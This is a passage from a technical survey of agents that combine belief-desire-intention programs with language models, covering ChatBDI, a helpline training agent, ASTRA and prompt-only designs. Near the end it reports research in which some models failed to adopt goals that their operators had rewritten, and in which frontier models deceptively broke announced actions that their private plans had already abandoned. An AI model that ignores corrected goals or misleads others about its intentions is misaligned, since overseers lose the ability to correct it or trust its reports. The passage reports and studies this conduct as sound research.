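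A wrong performative can do more harm than a wrong number. In Gatti and colleagues' tests, most performative errors came from questions phrased as statements and from commands such as "tell me", where the correct performative was `ask`. If a visitor types "tell me whether the door is locked" and the model picks `tell`, the doorkeeper acquires the belief `locked(door)`, even though the visitor was asking a question.

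ChatBDI has two safeguards, the distance threshold and the plan for reporting messages that an agent cannot process. They work for some failures and not for others:

| What the person types | What the agent receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A remark unlike anything in the vocabulary | Nothing | The threshold stops it and the user sees "not understood" |
| A request for something the agent cannot do | `achieve` with a goal that no plan handles | The agent's failure plan can report it |
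| A bid of 255 euros | `tell` with a bid of 155 euros | A false belief, with no warning |
| A question about whether the door is locked | `tell locked(door)` | A possibly false belief, with no warning |

The threshold cannot detect the model's errors because ChatBDInt applies it before the model writes anything. It checks only whether the sentence is about something the agent has a term for. "The door isn't locked" would probably pass as a close match for `locked(door)`, and the model would then have to translate the negation correctly. The failure plan doesn't help with the last two rows either, because the agent can process a well-formed `tell`. Under Vieira and colleagues' rules, if no plan responds to a new belief, the interpreter discards the event but keeps the belief.

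Gatti and colleagues say the "not understood" reply lets users rephrase and try again, but this helps only when the system notices a problem. Their algorithm sends the translation without first showing it to the user, who might have spotted a wrong price. In their auction demonstration, a human bidder competes with software agents and wins with his second bid. The auctioneer treats his bids like everyone else's, so a misread price would count as his bid.

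A programmer could limit the damage by naming sources in the plans. If the doorkeeper's plan required `locked(door)[percept]`, a visitor's mistranslated question could not satisfy that requirement. However, the programmer would have to revise the agent's program, and one of ChatBDI's main attractions is that it works with existing agents unchanged.

### How often the translation is right

Gatti and colleagues tested the translation of human messages on a new set of 229 sentences, each paired with the correct performative and content. They came from ten domains, including banking, cooking, house building and car control, with 20 to 30 sentences in each. The researchers ran the sentences through several models at six settings of temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies.

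| Task | Average accuracy | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Find the nearest literal | 82.9% | 87.3% |
| Choose the performative | 63.6% | above 90% |
| Write the exact content | 25.2% | 45% |
| Get both performative and content right | 17.5% | not reported |

The averages mix good models with poor ones, so they understate what a careful user could get. Someone who picked the best model for each of the first three tasks might get about 35% of messages completely right, if errors on the tasks were independent. But the 25.2% for content excludes mistakes in finding the literal, because the researchers gave the model literals that already began with the correct word. Counting those mistakes would lower the average for the whole chain from 17.5% to about 14.5%, again assuming independence.

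Exact matching is a strict standard, even though the scoring ignored differences in variable names. In one of Gatti and colleagues' examples, the model failed only because it used the wrong capitals and quotation marks. They suggest that simple post-processing might repair such errors, but that others would be hard to spot and fix. Even these small errors matter in Jason, because `paris` is a name but `Paris` is a variable that can stand for anything, and a string in quotation marks does not match the plain symbol. The outputs also differed from the correct terms by 15 characters on average, which suggests that many failures involved much more than a wrong capital.

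The scoring may have been too lenient about numbers. Gatti and colleagues list "number masking" among the formatting differences it ignored. If this has its usual meaning of replacing every number with a placeholder before comparing, a bid of 155 euros would have counted as a correct translation of a bid of 255.

The test of performatives also leaves out `achieve`. Gatti and colleagues list only `tell`, `askOne` and `askAll` as classes, so the published accuracy covers statements and questions but not requests to do something, which ChatBDI is also supposed to handle. In the short paper's demonstration, a user asks an agent to have a house built, and the agent then holds an auction among building companies. We don't know how reliably the system turns such requests into goals. Random guessing among three classes would average about 33%, so 63.6% looks weaker than it would in a test with all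 the performatives. Gatti and colleagues also don't break down the errors by type, so we can't tell how many would have given the agent a false belief and how many were less serious, such as confusing `askOne` with `askAll`, which would only return too many answers or too few.

The models were small (the best had 7 or 8 billion parameters) and ran on a 2021 laptop, taking about 11 seconds per translation. A current frontier model would very likely score higher. Fuciarelli, Ferrando and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about larger models in *Talk2Prolog*. They built a translator that uses grammatical rules instead of a language model. It outputs Prolog, a logic programming language whose facts look much like Jason's beliefs. For instance, it translates "Bob likes coffee" into `likes(bob, coffee)`. They tested whether separately translated sentences fitted together. After translating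 "The spider bites Peter", the program should be able to answer "Who is bitten by a spider?"

Talk2Prolog got 88% of these tests right. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 95% right when it received all the sentences at once with a simple prompt, but only 32% to 74% in the other three set-ups, including both where it translated one sentence at a time. Fuciarelli and colleagues attribute the drop to the model representing meanings inconsistently from one prompt to the next. People in a chat also send one message at a time, so a more capable model would not automatically solve ChatBDI's problem. But ChatBDI gives the model a literal from the agent's own vocabulary, which GPT-5.2 did not have in these tests, and this should reduce the inconsistency.

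Talk2Prolog could not replace the model in ChatBDI. It produces facts with at most two arguments, so it could not express Giacomo's bid, and it does not handle modal verbs, so it could not translate "could you let me in?" It also fails to produce a valid expression more often than GPT-5.2 does. For an agent's belief base, producing no expression is better than producing a wrong one, because it leaves the existing beliefs intact.

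### Narrower systems

A designer can also avoid many errors by giving the model less to decide. Laurent Frering, Gerald Steinbauer-Wagner and Andreas Holzinger (2025) connected a Jason agent to GPT-4o so that people could give a robot instructions in ordinary language. According to Gatti and colleagues, the model translates each instruction into a single predefined command, `goto(X, Y)`, using a prompt written for that robot. Because the model can only output this command, it cannot turn a question into a belief. It can only get the arguments wrong or issue the command when nobody asked for it. Gatti and colleagues present the restriction to one command as a limitation, which it is for a general-purpose tool.

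Gatti and colleagues acknowledge a similar trade-off with Dial4JaCa, an older system that connects Jason agents to Google's chatbot service Dialogflow. Dial4JaCa needs training data for each domain, but it is more reliable than ChatBDI in specialised uses such as allocating hospital beds.

ChatBDI is part of VEsNA, a framework that places Jason agents in three-dimensional virtual worlds. *Raise BDI Agents, First Steps* (Gatti, 2026) describes a translation process that first classifies the message's performative and then looks for a template among the agent's beliefs, plans or both. Classifying the performative first could keep the system from matching a request against a belief, but Gatti reports no new accuracy figures.

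### From the agent's messages back to English

Gatti and colleagues claim that ChatBDI gives language models an "intentional brain" that makes up for their lack of goals and intentions as speakers. The claim has some merit, because the doorkeeper sends a visitor a message only when a plan on its intention stack calls for it, and a person can look up that plan. But the intention determines only the formal message. The language model writes the sentence that the visitor reads, and the doorkeeper cannot check that sentence because it does not understand English.

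Gatti and colleagues make much the same concession in a table that compares five kinds of conversational partner. They note that when BDI is combined with a language model, "agent intent may be distorted" and control is not guaranteed. The ratings are based on their experience rather than an experiment. They also call the model a "language actuator", which fits better than calling it a brain, because an actuator carries out a decision made elsewhere and can malfunction.

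The same translator also explains plans. When a user asks how an agent responds to an event, ChatBDInt requests the relevant plan through `askHow` and prompts the model to describe it. Gatti and colleagues demonstrate this with a household robot that brings its owner beer but limits the amount to protect the owner's health. When a user asks how the owner gets a beer, the system explains the conditions and actions of each relevant plan.

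Their tests measured only the translation of people's sentences into formal messages, not the accuracy of such descriptions. Translating formal messages into sentences is probably easier, as Gatti and colleagues argue, because the message already states its performative and its symbols usually resemble ordinary words. Still, a small omission can change the meaning of a plan. If the model described the doorkeeper's P3 but left out `not has(key)`, a reader would conclude that the agent calls the porter whenever it needs to open a locked door. A test could count how often a description drops a condition or adds an action that is not in the plan.

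`askHow` retrieves a plan from the library, so even a perfect description of that plan would only show what the agent might do in response to an event. A user would most naturally ask which plan the agent used on a particular occasion and why, and `askHow` doesn't provide that information.

*AgentSpeaX* (Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, 2026), by the three ChatBDI researchers and two colleagues, takes up this problem and argues that an explanation should come from a record of what the agent did. The method requires a time-stamped trace of the agent's beliefs, chosen plans and actions. It adds two performatives, `AskWhy` and `TellWhy`, and the answer to a question lists the goals, beliefs and preferences that contributed to a given action at a given moment. If the doorkeeper called the porter, the answer would include the goal of opening the door, the belief that it was locked, and the fact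 that P2 did not apply. The answer can include P2 because Jason tries plans in the order they appear, so the explainer checks which earlier plans failed. If the agent never performed the action, the explainer returns no reasons for it.

This comes much closer to a faithful report, but it is not yet a finished tool. In their case study of a cleaning robot, Winikoff and colleagues converted the Jason trace by hand into the form their explainer takes as input. The explainer returns a structured list, and the researchers leave open how to present it to people. If a language model turned the list into prose, someone would have to check that step too.

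The method also only partly handles plans that start when the agent gains or loses a belief, which is how Maria might respond to Giacomo's message. A trace of her execution could not reveal a mistranslation either. If ChatBDI translated Giacomo's offer of 255 euros as 155, the trace would correctly show that Maria acted on a bid of 155 euros from him, and only the original chat would show what he had offered.

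## A helpline training agent: language-model replies around a rule-based BDI core

A training agent from Delft University of Technology plays a bullied child who has contacted a helpline by text chat, and trainee counsellors practise on it. In ChatBDI, the BDI program fixes the content of each message before a language model puts it into English. The Delft agent usually works in the same order, but when its BDI program has no suitable reply, a language model writes one. *Controlled Yet Natural* (Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman, 2025) describes the design and two studies of it. *Combining LLMs with BDI Systems for Training Children's Helpline Counsellors* (Denga, 2025) gives the exact prompts.

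Helplines often train volunteers through role play, which takes a lot of staff time. Lilobot, an earlier and wholly rule-based agent, offered an alternative by playing a child in a chat with the trainee. Trainees have to follow a five-phase model: build rapport, clarify the child's story, set a goal for the conversation, work towards it, and wrap up. If they don't, the simulated child may leave the chat. Counsellors who tried Lilobot saw its potential, but it struggled with complex sentences and repeated itself. The Delft researchers added a language model to fix these problems and left the BDI rules unchanged.

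### One exchange, step by step

The simulated child has 17 beliefs, such as the belief that the counsellor can be trusted. Each belief has a numerical value, whereas a fact in an AgentSpeak(L) belief base is either present or absent. The child also has desires, such as wanting the counsellor to call the school. The researchers use "intent" as a label for the purpose of the counsellor's message, not for the child's intentions.

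| Step | Carried out by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Write a message | Trainee | "How does that make you feel?" |
| Recognise the intent | Language model | `request_unknown_feeling` |
| Update the beliefs | Rules | The belief that the counsellor can be trusted rises |
| Select a response | Rules | Four stored replies, one of which begins "It makes me sad" |
| Word the reply | Language model | A new sentence similar to the four |

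To recognise the intent, the system compares the message's embedding with those of more than 2,000 labelled examples. It gives the closest examples to the language model, which returns one of their labels or "unknown". So the language model determines whether the message fits any of these labels, whereas ChatBDI uses a distance threshold.

The rules then update the child's state. For example, a message labelled `ack-empathize` adds 0.1 to belief B05, which is that the counsellor understands the child. Changes in belief can change which desire is active, and the system selects a response that suits both the child's state and the counsellor's intent. The old Lilobot picked one of four stored replies at random, whereas the new system gives all four to the language model as examples.

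The prompt for wording the reply contains the child's name, where the bullying happens, the current goal, the counsellor's message and the four examples, but no belief values or earlier conversation. Trust can affect the wording only through the goal and the examples, which the rules select. A belief's influence is therefore easy to trace until the last step, where the model may add details. In one transcript from the experiment, a child called Daisy says that the bullies are mean about her clothes and hair. A reader can't tell whether this detail came from a stored reply or from the model.

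### When the bypass fires

The bypass runs when the recognition step returns "unknown". The message may be off topic, or the model may have failed to recognise an ordinary question. In these cases, the old Lilobot used a stock line tied to the active desire, such as "I want you to call my school". The line was clumsy, but it matched the desire the program had recorded for the child.

The bypass instead sends the language model a prompt with the child's name, the place, the current goal and the counsellor's message, but no example replies, belief values or earlier conversation. The model's reply goes straight to the trainee. An unrecognised message cannot change the child's state. Neither Denga nor Al Owayyed and colleagues describe any step that adds the model's reply to the belief base.

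Suppose a trainee asks, "Do you have any hobbies?", a question that Denga's test set marks as unknown. The model might reply (this example is invented), "I used to play football with my cousin Sam, but now he picks on me too." The child's recorded state includes nothing about football or a cousin. If the trainee later asks who the bullies are, the system recognises the question and retrieves stored replies that don't mention Sam. The model can't correct the inconsistency because its prompt doesn't include the earlier answer.

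A mismatch about trust could do more harm to the training. If a trainee writes, "That's a lot to carry around all week," and the system fails to recognise this as empathy, the bypass might produce "Thanks, you really get it" while B05 stays at its old value. The child would sound won over, but the rules would still operate as if the counsellor didn't understand, and the child might refuse to open up a few messages later. B05 would keep its behavioural grounding, since it still affects what the rules select, but the child's reply would not be a faithful report, because it describes a state that the program doesn't hold.

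*Interactive Simulation-Based Learning Tools for Training Children's Helpline Counsellors* (Al Owayyed, 2026) describes a version, tested with three helpline experts, in which trainees can also ask for feedback on the child's current situation. That feedback draws on the BDI state, so in this example it could describe the child as not feeling understood just after the child said they did.

The bypass fired on only five of the experts' 78 messages. Al Owayyed concludes that the BDI model still makes most of the decisions, which seems right for these sessions. But beginners may stray from the expected questions more often, and Al Owayyed did not analyse how often the bypass fired in the larger experiment. The count also doesn't show whether the other 73 messages received the right labels.

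### What the script study measured

In the first study, four coders judged the system on short scripts. Three had a background in computer science and one was a medical student. To test intent recognition, the researchers wrote 12 counsellor messages containing 14 intents. The language model identified all 14, the rule-based recogniser 12 and the median coder 13.

Denga's detailed results make the perfect score harder to interpret. One message is a question about what the child would say to the bullies if it could speak to them. The answer key labels this as asking whether the child has responded to the bullying, and none of the four coders chose that label. The question about hobbies was the only message for which the right answer was "unknown", so the study tested the condition that triggers the bypass only once.

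The coders also rated 24 replies from 1 to 7 without knowing their source. People had written eight for the old system, and the model had written eight from examples and eight through the bypass. The model's 16 replies averaged 6.30, and the human-written ones averaged 6.28. Al Owayyed and colleagues estimated a 70% probability that the model's replies were at most negligibly worse.

Pooling hides a difference between the two kinds of generated reply. In Denga's figures, replies based on examples averaged 6.50 and bypass replies averaged 6.11. Two bypass replies scored below 4 for coherence in the context of bullying. The gap may not mean much, because the bypass replies answered different messages and the coders often disagreed, but one would expect lower scores when the model has no examples to follow.

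The five statements that the coders rated concern whether a reply is in coherent English, answers the previous message and makes sense, both in general and in the context of bullying. None of them mentions the child's state, although Al Owayyed and colleagues describe the ratings as a check that the replies suited that state as well as the conversation. The invented reply about cousin Sam could score 7 on all five statements.

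### What the experiment measured

The second study compared the whole system with the rule-based version. The researchers recruited 37 adults online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, which the Dutch children's helpline requires of its volunteers. Each person spent 15 minutes counselling each agent, in random order and with a different bullying scenario each time. The language model, Llama 3.2, was slow, so the researchers delayed the rule-based agent's replies to match. Participants then rated the agents on scales from −3 to 3.

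| Measure | With language model | Rule-based | Probability that the language-model version is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like behaviour | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.975 |
| Natural behaviour | 0.14 | −0.19 | 0.905 |
| Engagement | 2.01 | 1.84 | 0.845 |
| Attitude towards the child | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.988 |
| Overall experience | 0.46 | −0.02 | 0.991 |

Of the 37 participants, 26 preferred the version with the language model. Al Owayyed and colleagues report credible support for greater believability, which they measured as human-like and natural behaviour. The evidence for natural behaviour is weaker than this suggests. On the conventional significance test they had preregistered, human-like behaviour (p = 0.04) and attitude (p = 0.02) improved significantly, but natural behaviour (p = 0.18) and engagement (p = 0.29) did not.

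The experiment changed recognition, wording and the bypass all at once, so we can't tell from it which of them people liked. Al Owayyed acknowledges that unconstrained replies could explain some of the gain in believability if the bypass fired often. Complaints about abrupt endings fell from seven to three, even though both versions had the same rules for when the child leaves. Better recognition might explain this, or some clumsy messages may have gone to the bypass and so never counted against the trainee.

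Participants saw the chat and a summary of the five phases, but not the child's beliefs or desires, so they could not tell when a reply did not match the stored state. The researchers could have measured agreement by logging the state at each reply and asking coders whether the reply matched it.

The experiment did not measure learning either. Al Owayyed reports a separate trial with 346 people in which practising with the rule-based agent improved learning, and adding feedback improved it further. An earlier evaluation, *Lilobot*, found that counsellors' confidence in their skills fell after training with the agent. Neither result shows whether more believable wording helps people learn.

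### Why a trainer would keep the rules

A training conversation has to present particular difficulties, even if a real child might not. If trainees are supposed to learn to build trust before looking for solutions, the simulated child must hold back until they have built it. Rules can guarantee this for every trainee, and the trainer can look up why the child held back.

In Al Owayyed's study, three experts from the Dutch children's helpline and a suicide prevention helpline compared a script from the Delft agent with one from GPT-4o, which played a bullied child without an explicit model of the child's mind. When the trainee asked for possible solutions, the GPT-4o child listed and weighed several, while the Delft child said it didn't know. The Delft child had also asked the trainee to call its school, and the trainee had to redirect this request because the child would say goodbye and leave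 if the trainee simply refused.

The experts thought such hurdles gave the trainee something to learn from, and they didn't clearly find any in the GPT-4o script. They also said the GPT-4o child opened up quickly, whereas the Delft child needed to trust the counsellor first. But they found the sudden exit too strict and wanted warning signs so that a trainee could recover. This is weak evidence that a training agent needs rules, since it comes from three people and one script per system. A newer model told to be wary might hold back too, though its developers would have to test whether it did so reliably.

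The experts also agreed that trainees benefit from varied challenges and reactions, but learn little from different wording for the same behaviour. In the Delft agent, the rules supply most of the challenges, and the language model supplies most of the varied wording. Better rules may therefore help training more than varied wording does, even though the wording was the improvement participants could see most easily.

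Denga tried letting language models update the child's beliefs. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 and Mistral either broke the update rules or invented new belief values. Current models would probably do much better, but an ordinary program can make these updates, such as adding 0.1 to a belief, without error.

### Where a conversational agent keeps its intentions

The Delft agent's rules select the child's active desire, and the system copies it into the prompt as the current goal. Other conversational agents store their goals in different places. *Conv-BDI* (Walker, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) offers a framework from the University of Bamberg for comparing them. The framework adds to BDI a purpose (the reason the agent exists), guidelines that constrain how it behaves, and a fuller account of actions. It defines an intention as a "Desire in Focus", a goal the agent has committed to. If a user wants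 a train ticket and a hotel room, the agent has two desires, and the one it works on first is its intention.

Walker and colleagues apply the framework to seven existing systems without running experiments. They find explicit desires or intentions in four of them, either in a separate module or in the prompt. In the other three, the desires and intentions are implicit in the design. The chatbot Generative BST, for example, has them only in its trained parameters, so changing them requires further training.

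A person can find an agent's explicit goal, but that goal need not be the one that produces the reply. The instructions for AutoTOD, a travel assistant controlled entirely by prompting, list tasks such as finding a restaurant. The language model selects among them, so a person reading the list cannot tell which of the possible tasks the assistant is currently pursuing. The Delft agent records which desire is active, but on the bypass that desire is just one line in a prompt, and the model's reply may not reflect it.

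Walker and colleagues also say that an agent needs at least the recent dialogue to respond coherently. Adding it to Denga's bypass prompt would help the child stay consistent about Sam, but B05 would still not change when the child said it felt understood. The framework makes updating beliefs after an action optional, since not every result is worth saving. A designer could have a second model read each bypass reply and update the beliefs to match. The child's replies would then match its stored beliefs more often, but a language model would be changing beliefs that the Delft researchers had left to the rules.

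## Choosing the next action: ASTRA programs and agents described only in a prompt

In the Delft agent, rules select what the child wants, and a language model helps with what it says. Other designers let the model choose what the agent does, in two ways. Some write an ordinary agent program, for example in the language ASTRA, that queries a model and then applies its own rules to the answer. Others use only a prompt that describes the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions, and the model replies with an action. The difference matters most once an agent has committed to something, because an intention in Bratman's sense should persist when a more attractive option appears.

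### Calling a model from ASTRA

ASTRA descends from AgentSpeak(L) and has the same events, context conditions and plans. Collier, Beaumont and Ciortea, in *astra-langchain4j* (January 2026), describe a library that lets an ASTRA plan call OpenAI's or Google's models. The call takes one line. In simplified form, a plan for choosing a move in tic-tac-toe looks like this:

```
rule +?location(int row, int column) : token(string t) & board(JsonNode b) {
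    (fill the prompt template with b and t)
    model.chat(template, string reply);
    (read row and column out of the reply)
}
```

The question mark indicates a request for information, in this case which square to play. The context condition fetches two beliefs, the agent's token and the state of the board, and the plan inserts them into the prompt. The prompt specifies a fixed answer format so that a second template can extract the two numbers.

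The library can also collect beliefs automatically. A programmer pairs a type of belief with a sentence template, so that `on(b, a)` becomes "block b is on top of a". When the plan calls the model, the library searches the belief base and adds a sentence to the prompt for each match. Deleting a belief removes its sentence from the next prompt, but the model's answer might not change.

The interpreter treats the reply only as text. The plan's remaining lines determine whether that text becomes a belief, a goal or an action, and Collier and colleagues' three example programs cover all three cases.

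### Travel plans, tic-tac-toe and towers

The first program plans a trip to Nepal. It copies an example from AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for teams of language-model agents, in which a planner, a local guide, a language adviser and a summariser take turns. In ASTRA, all four run the same short program and differ only in two beliefs, which hold the role's description and instructions. A coordinator sends each of them the task along with the earlier answers. It stores each reply as a belief of the form `responded(name, result)`, which triggers the next step. This belief has good input grounding because it records only that, for example, the local guide sent a certain text, which is true even if the text recommends a temple that doesn't exist.

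Before calling the model, each assistant also sends the coordinator an `agree` message. *Empty Commitments* (2026) distinguishes between an agent persisting in its own intentions and making a promise to another agent, and notes that a promise is defective if the speaker cannot keep it. Here, a rule triggers the promise before anything has checked whether the model can do the task.

In the second program, the model's reply becomes a move in tic-tac-toe against a simple player that always takes the first free square. GPT-4o-mini lost consistently, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did no better. The model sometimes picked an occupied square, even though the board was among the agent's beliefs. The simple player checks its beliefs for a free square before moving, but the plan that calls the model, as Collier and colleagues print it, does not. One extra condition in that plan could have blocked every illegal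 move.

The researchers also tried two more elaborate versions. In one, the model evaluated its own proposed move and chose again if it rated the move as bad. It sometimes rejected moves that would have stopped the opponent from winning, and sometimes rejected every available move and got stuck in a loop. In the other, the program first asked the model whether it could lose from the current position, and used a more defensive prompt if so. At one point this version beat the simple player consistently, but when the researchers ran the same code on another day, it started losing again. A reader of the code can trace how the yes-or-no answer affects the choice of prompt, but the program keeps the answer in a temporary variable, so the belief base never records a belief that the agent could lose.

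The third program stacks blocks with a gripper. When Collier and colleagues asked the model for one action at a time, it sometimes chose the right first block but then struggled with the second move. They had more success asking for the whole sequence. The program turns each step in the sequence into a goal, such as picking up block b. The plan for that goal sends the command to the gripper and waits until the agent believes it is holding the block. The agent moves to the next step only when its beliefs confirm the previous one.

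This worked for a tower of a, b and c, from the bottom up. When the researchers changed the target to b, a and d, the model returned a plan much like the first one, so the goal failed this accidental test of behavioural grounding. The prompt used a tower of a and b to explain the task, which may have biased the model towards that order.

Collier and colleagues concluded that models are easy to call from an agent language, and that many workflows built from several agents would fit into one agent's plans. They also found that models make inconsistent decisions and are poor at complex reasoning, but they reported no counts of games or trials. Their conclusion about reasoning is out of date, because GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash are small models from 2024 and current models should have little trouble with three blocks. Whatever the model, ASTRA gives programmers a place to check an answer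 before the agent acts on it, but they have to write the check themselves.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions as parts of a prompt

Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *A Structured Prompting based on Belief-Desire-Intention Model*, used the BDI categories to structure a prompt so that GPT-4 would plan helpful actions on its own initiative and show people its rationale. In an invented example, a service robot's model might write that it believes a guest is cold, wants the guest to be comfortable and intends to bring a blanket, and then list the steps. The three-page paper reports preliminary experiments in which the method helped with planning and improved the explanations, though an explanation can improve without becoming more faithful. The stated intention to bring a blanket may well influence the steps that follow, but no interpreter checks that they match it, so the model could list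 the steps for making tea instead.

In *Verification of Reasoning Ability using BDI Logic and Large Language Model*, Gondo, Sakaji and Noda (2024) wrote the mental states as logical formulas. They wanted to improve GPT-4's ability to detect lies in Werewolf, a party game in which villagers vote to eliminate a hidden werewolf. Their five-player version has two villagers, a seer, a werewolf and a "possessed" player who is on the werewolf's side. GPT-4 translates the other players' remarks into formulas, writes the agent's next action as a formula, translates that formula back into ordinary language, and chooses whom to vote for.

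The notation extends Rao and Georgeff's logic to several agents, but GPT-4 reads the formulas as text. No theorem prover works on them, so nothing enforces axioms such as the one that rules out contradictory beliefs. The translations also use the categories of belief, desire and intention loosely. In one example, a player's suggestion to hang Dieter becomes a belief about what everyone would learn by voting for him, even though the notation has operators for desires and intentions.

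Still, the formulas are more than headings, because the voting step receives the conversation only in this form. If the translation leaves out an accusation, the vote cannot take it into account. Gondo and colleagues ran 100 games with each kind of villager against a mix of opponents:

| Villager | Games won | Votes against the werewolf | Votes against the werewolf or the possessed player |
|---|---|---|---|
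| BDI formulas, 4 examples in the prompt | 51% | 34% | 54% |
| BDI formulas, 18 examples in the prompt | 59% | 35% | 60% |
| GPT-4 without formulas | 66% | 39% | 68% |
| GPT-3.5 without formulas | 65% | 31% | 57% |

GPT-4 without formulas did best on every measure. Gondo and colleagues blame the BDI agent's low win rate on the translation back into ordinary language, which produced unnatural sentences that made the other players suspicious.

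In a second experiment, all the opponents used GPT-4, and the BDI villager received extra examples of werewolves' remarks. It cast 63% of its votes against the werewolf's side, compared with 57% for the ordinary GPT-4 villager in the same games. On the second day, when both had more conversation to go on, the BDI villager cast 39 of its 43 votes against that side, and the ordinary villager cast 19 of 33. The overall difference could easily be due to chance, but the second-day difference probably isn't.

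So the formulas may help GPT-4 reason about liars, but the experiments don't show whether it uses them according to their logical meaning. One could test this by negating a single formula and seeing whether the vote changes. In a later design by Gondo, Sakaji and Noda, a language model only guesses at other agents' intentions, and logical inference then checks the guesses.

Ling, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Blueprint to Reality*, built a social simulation called SocaSim to study how trust and social ties affect cooperation among older people. They define an agent's action as

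Act ← BDI(f, B, D, I, S, M),

where f is a language model, B, D and I are the agent's belief, desire and intention, S is its social position (such as age, income and education), and M is its memory. The intention is one input among several, and nothing in the formula requires the action to match it.

Commitments in SocaSim are correspondingly weak. In each round, some agents propose joint projects, and their neighbours accept or decline. Each agent that accepted then decides privately, in another model call, whether to honour the commitment. A project succeeds if more than half of the participants honour theirs. This suits a study of trust, since people sometimes break promises, but accepting a proposal does not determine what the agent will do.

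When Ling and colleagues removed the BDI module, cooperation fell by 71.6%. However, that module makes the agents' decisions, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the BDI categories. A fairer comparison would have given the model the same information without the BDI labels. Ling and colleagues also asked 20 simulated and 20 real older adults whether they would use an elderly-care platform in eight scenarios. The proportions willing to use it in the two groups had a correlation of 0.974, although the simulated people reacted more extremely.

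In another experiment, which bears more directly on grounding, Ling and colleagues raised the initial trust of agents with low socioeconomic status by one point, up to a maximum of five. Adoption of the platform across all 200 agents rose from 73.2% to 84.5%, and the number of times agents changed their minds fell from 51 to 38. The stored trust value therefore affects behaviour in the expected direction, at least on average. They did not run a similar test on the agents' intentions.

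### One delivery under both designs

Suppose a robot has agreed to take a parcel to room 12 by noon. On the way it meets the director, who asks it to fetch some coffee and says it will only take a minute. In the first design, an agent program asks a model what to do about the request. In the notation of the door agent, it might look like this:

```
committed(parcel).

R1   +request(T)         : true                    <- ask_model(T, Answer); !handle(T, Answer).
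R2   +!handle(T, now)    : not committed(parcel)   <- !do(T).
R3   +!handle(T, now)    : committed(parcel)       <- +waiting(T).
R4   +!handle(T, later)  : true                    <- +waiting(T).
R5   +delivered(parcel)  : true                    <- -committed(parcel).
```

If the model answers "now", R2 does not apply because the robot is committed to the parcel, so R3 puts the coffee on a waiting list. R5 ends the commitment once the robot believes it has delivered the parcel. A full program would also need rules for a cancelled parcel and a blocked route. *Proactive AI* (2026) notes that Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque formalised the conditions under which a change in belief permits an agent to drop a goal.

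Without rules like these, the interpreter would not prevent the request from interrupting the delivery. The request could start a second intention, and if the selection function advanced that one first, the robot would go to the coffee machine while the delivery remained on its list of intentions.

In the second design, the robot's state is a prompt:

```
BELIEFS     You are carrying a parcel for room 12. It is due at noon.
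DESIRES     Deliver parcels on time. Be helpful to staff.
INTENTION   Take the parcel to room 12.
NEW EVENT   The director wants coffee and says it will only take a minute.
What do you do next?
```

The model may well continue to room 12. If it does, that is because its training leads it to give the line about the intention more weight than the desire to be helpful and the director's assurance. If it chooses the coffee instead and writes a new intention to match, the next prompt may contain nothing about the delivery.

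Someone who reads the log afterwards can verify different things in each case:

| Question | Agent program | Prompt only |
|---|---|---|
| Was the robot committed to the delivery when the director spoke? | Yes, `committed(parcel)` was in the belief base | The prompt included a sentence to that effect |
| Did the commitment affect what it did? | Yes, it ruled out R2 and allowed R3 | One run can't show this. Someone would have to remove the line and run the model again, several times |
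| Could a different answer from the model have sent it for coffee? | No, R2 stays blocked until the commitment ends | Yes, the model's answer is the decision |
| Why did the model favour the coffee, if it did? | Unknown | Unknown, even if the model wrote down a reason |

Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, found that people want explanations from a kitchen-cleaning robot when it surprises them, and prefer short ones that state the intention behind the confusing action. A robot running an ASTRA program and one described only in a prompt could both tell the director, "I have to deliver a parcel first". We could confirm this from the ASTRA robot's log, but we would need to run further tests to find out whether it was true of the other robot.

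### How firmly a model holds a written goal

Lawton and colleagues list forgotten commitments among the weaknesses of language models that a BDI architecture could correct. But recent models keep to a written goal quite well under direct pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to maximise profit while managing a simulated hedge fund, and used news and stakeholder messages to press them to reduce emissions instead. They scored drift from 0, when the whole budget was in stocks that served the stated goal, to 1, when it was all in stocks that served the opposite goal. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed at or near zero. This suggests that the robot that runs on a prompt would probably deliver the parcel.

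The models did worse when their history conflicted with the goal. In one test, newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting, and GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently resisted drift across settings. In a second test, Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its instructions to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal.

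For those two models, the declared goal no longer guided behaviour. A robot controlled by such a model might keep heading for room 12 after someone had changed its intention to room 14. Persisting with a task therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is acting on its written intention, since it may just be continuing what it did before. The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

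It also matters which statement of intention the log contains. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three frontier models in repeated games in which each model wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others and then acted. When a model departed from its announcement, its private plan usually already included the departure, as it did in more than 90% of cases in the conditions with the most deception. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break almost every announcement in another. If the delivery robot behaved like this, its private plan would be a better guide to its next move than its message to room 12.

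### Letting the model propose and rules decide

*Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, which recommends that models only suggest beliefs and plans, describes three kinds of rule for governing them. Adoption filters determine when a suggested goal becomes an intention, for example after a feasibility check or a person's approval. Execution monitors check whether circumstances still support the intention. Reconsideration policies set how often the agent may replan and which signals can trigger replanning. For the delivery robot, R2 and R3 form a small adoption filter. An execution monitor would detect if the parcel fell off, and a reconsideration policy would keep the robot from replanning the delivery whenever someone spoke to it.

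Agiollo and Omicini also favour combining learned models with symbolic checks. They survey learned intention filters, which work implicitly, but would prefer to use learned models to speed up a reliable symbolic filter, because a model on its own may hallucinate or fail in unfamiliar situations.

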